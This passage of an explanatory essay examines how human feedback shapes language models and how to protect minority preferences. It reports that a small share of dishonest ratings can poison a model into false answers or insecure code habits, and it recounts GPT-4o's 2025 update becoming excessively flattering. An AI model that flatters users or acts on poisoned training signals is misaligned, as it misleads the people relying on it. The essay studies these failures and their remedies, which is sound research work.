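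The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the usual amounts of dishonest feedback, it went back to its earlier answers about both the animal and the news. With 5,000 dishonest ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Code was the exception. An insecure habit appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 ratings, perhaps because the model had already learned the habit and needed little further training to show it. A second training method also produced much smaller effects. The study shows that one user's votes can matter, but a company could cap the ratings it takes from one account.

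Public leaderboards that rank language models often use the Bradley–Terry formula too. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. The two votes recorded defeats of the second-placed model by models ranked 43rd and 45th. Each result affects a score in proportion to how surprising it is under the formula, so a defeat given a 5% chance has almost twice the effect of a defeat by an equal. The two leading models were nearly tied, however, so the change in their order is weak evidence about their quality. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

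A developer's own rewards can spread a quirk even when no user is dishonest. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase in its models' mentions of goblins and gremlins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

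The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, but during training the creatures became more common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 still had the quirk, although it never offered the personality. The 2.5% is a share of what users saw, and OpenAI doesn't give the personality's share of the reward training. Still, this is good evidence that behaviour rewarded in one context can spread to others, especially if no other reward discourages it.

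In an earlier case, a very large group of raters shared a slight leaning. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the changes together probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have cancelled that leaning.

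### When one reward erases a minority

A single reward can also harm a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for them but badly hurts the students who need the money.

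Suppose 80% of users are well off and rate the advice 20 without the grant information and 19 with it. The other 20% rate it 0 without the information and 20 with it. Including the information raises the average rating from 16 to 19.2. But a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, so if everyone reports their preference accurately, 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by log 4, or about 1.4.

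Pooling judgments can erase the preference of even a large minority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if slightly more than half of the annotators prefer one of two answers, a model trained with either RLHF or Nash learning will always give that answer when nothing keeps the model close to its starting point. A tiny change in opinion can then switch the model's answer. In practice, developers usually limit how far the model moves, which softens the effect.

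### What each remedy protects

The table applies several remedies to the grant example.

| Method | Does the chatbot mention the grant? | Minority it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single reward | Never | None by design |
| Proportional answers | In a fifth of its answers | Any group, according to its size |
| Low end of the spread of scores | Always, if it learns how badly the omission hurts some users | People with strong objections |
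| Worst-off group first | Always | Small groups with a lot to lose |
| Agreement across groups | Only if it already did | Groups that want to keep the default |

Kim and colleagues favour giving each group's preferred answer in proportion to the group's size. Their method limits how often a group can get its favourite answer by lying, and the limit rises with the group's size. But group sizes can't always be worked out from comparisons. If half of the annotators rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, every pair ties. The same happens if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, even though half of the annotators now put B first and nobody did before. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent with the data and choose a mix of answers to suit them. Proportionality has a drawback when one answer is harmful, because if 1% of people like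 abusive replies, the model would give abusive replies 1% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, so a cautious developer can judge answers by the low end. They tested it on data that combined comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, each covering half of the data, so the test doesn't show how a small group of people would fare. The method might also fail the low-income students. Comparing just two answers shows how much people disagree about the pair but not which answer causes the disagreement, so the model could treat the grant information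 as the risky choice.

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off, so a group of 0.1% gets the same protection as one of 40%. This is the strongest remedy for a small group with a lot at stake, but it also rewards exaggeration, and Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that annotators can manipulate it.

A gentler version, from Wojtowicz and colleagues, maximises average welfare on the condition that no person or group falls below a chosen floor. This gives extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, the floors prevented the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. A small number of people accounted for most of that drop. Whoever sets the floors has to decide how much welfare everyone else should give up to meet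 them.

Even a successful method for protecting groups would cover only those its developer had listed. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee for the average user doesn't extend to subgroups, and seeks a guarantee that covers many overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of 20 overlapping groups could mean about a million problems, each with very little data.

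Requiring agreement across groups makes it hard for any one group to push through a change. The social network X uses a rule like this for Community Notes, which appear on a post only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate them helpful. A coordinated bloc gains little by adding more votes, since it also needs support from people unlike its members. But each recognised group gets something close to a veto, so where groups disagree, the developer's default stays in place. In the example with A, B and C, both groups would agree to reject C in favour of B but would never agree on whether to replace B with A.
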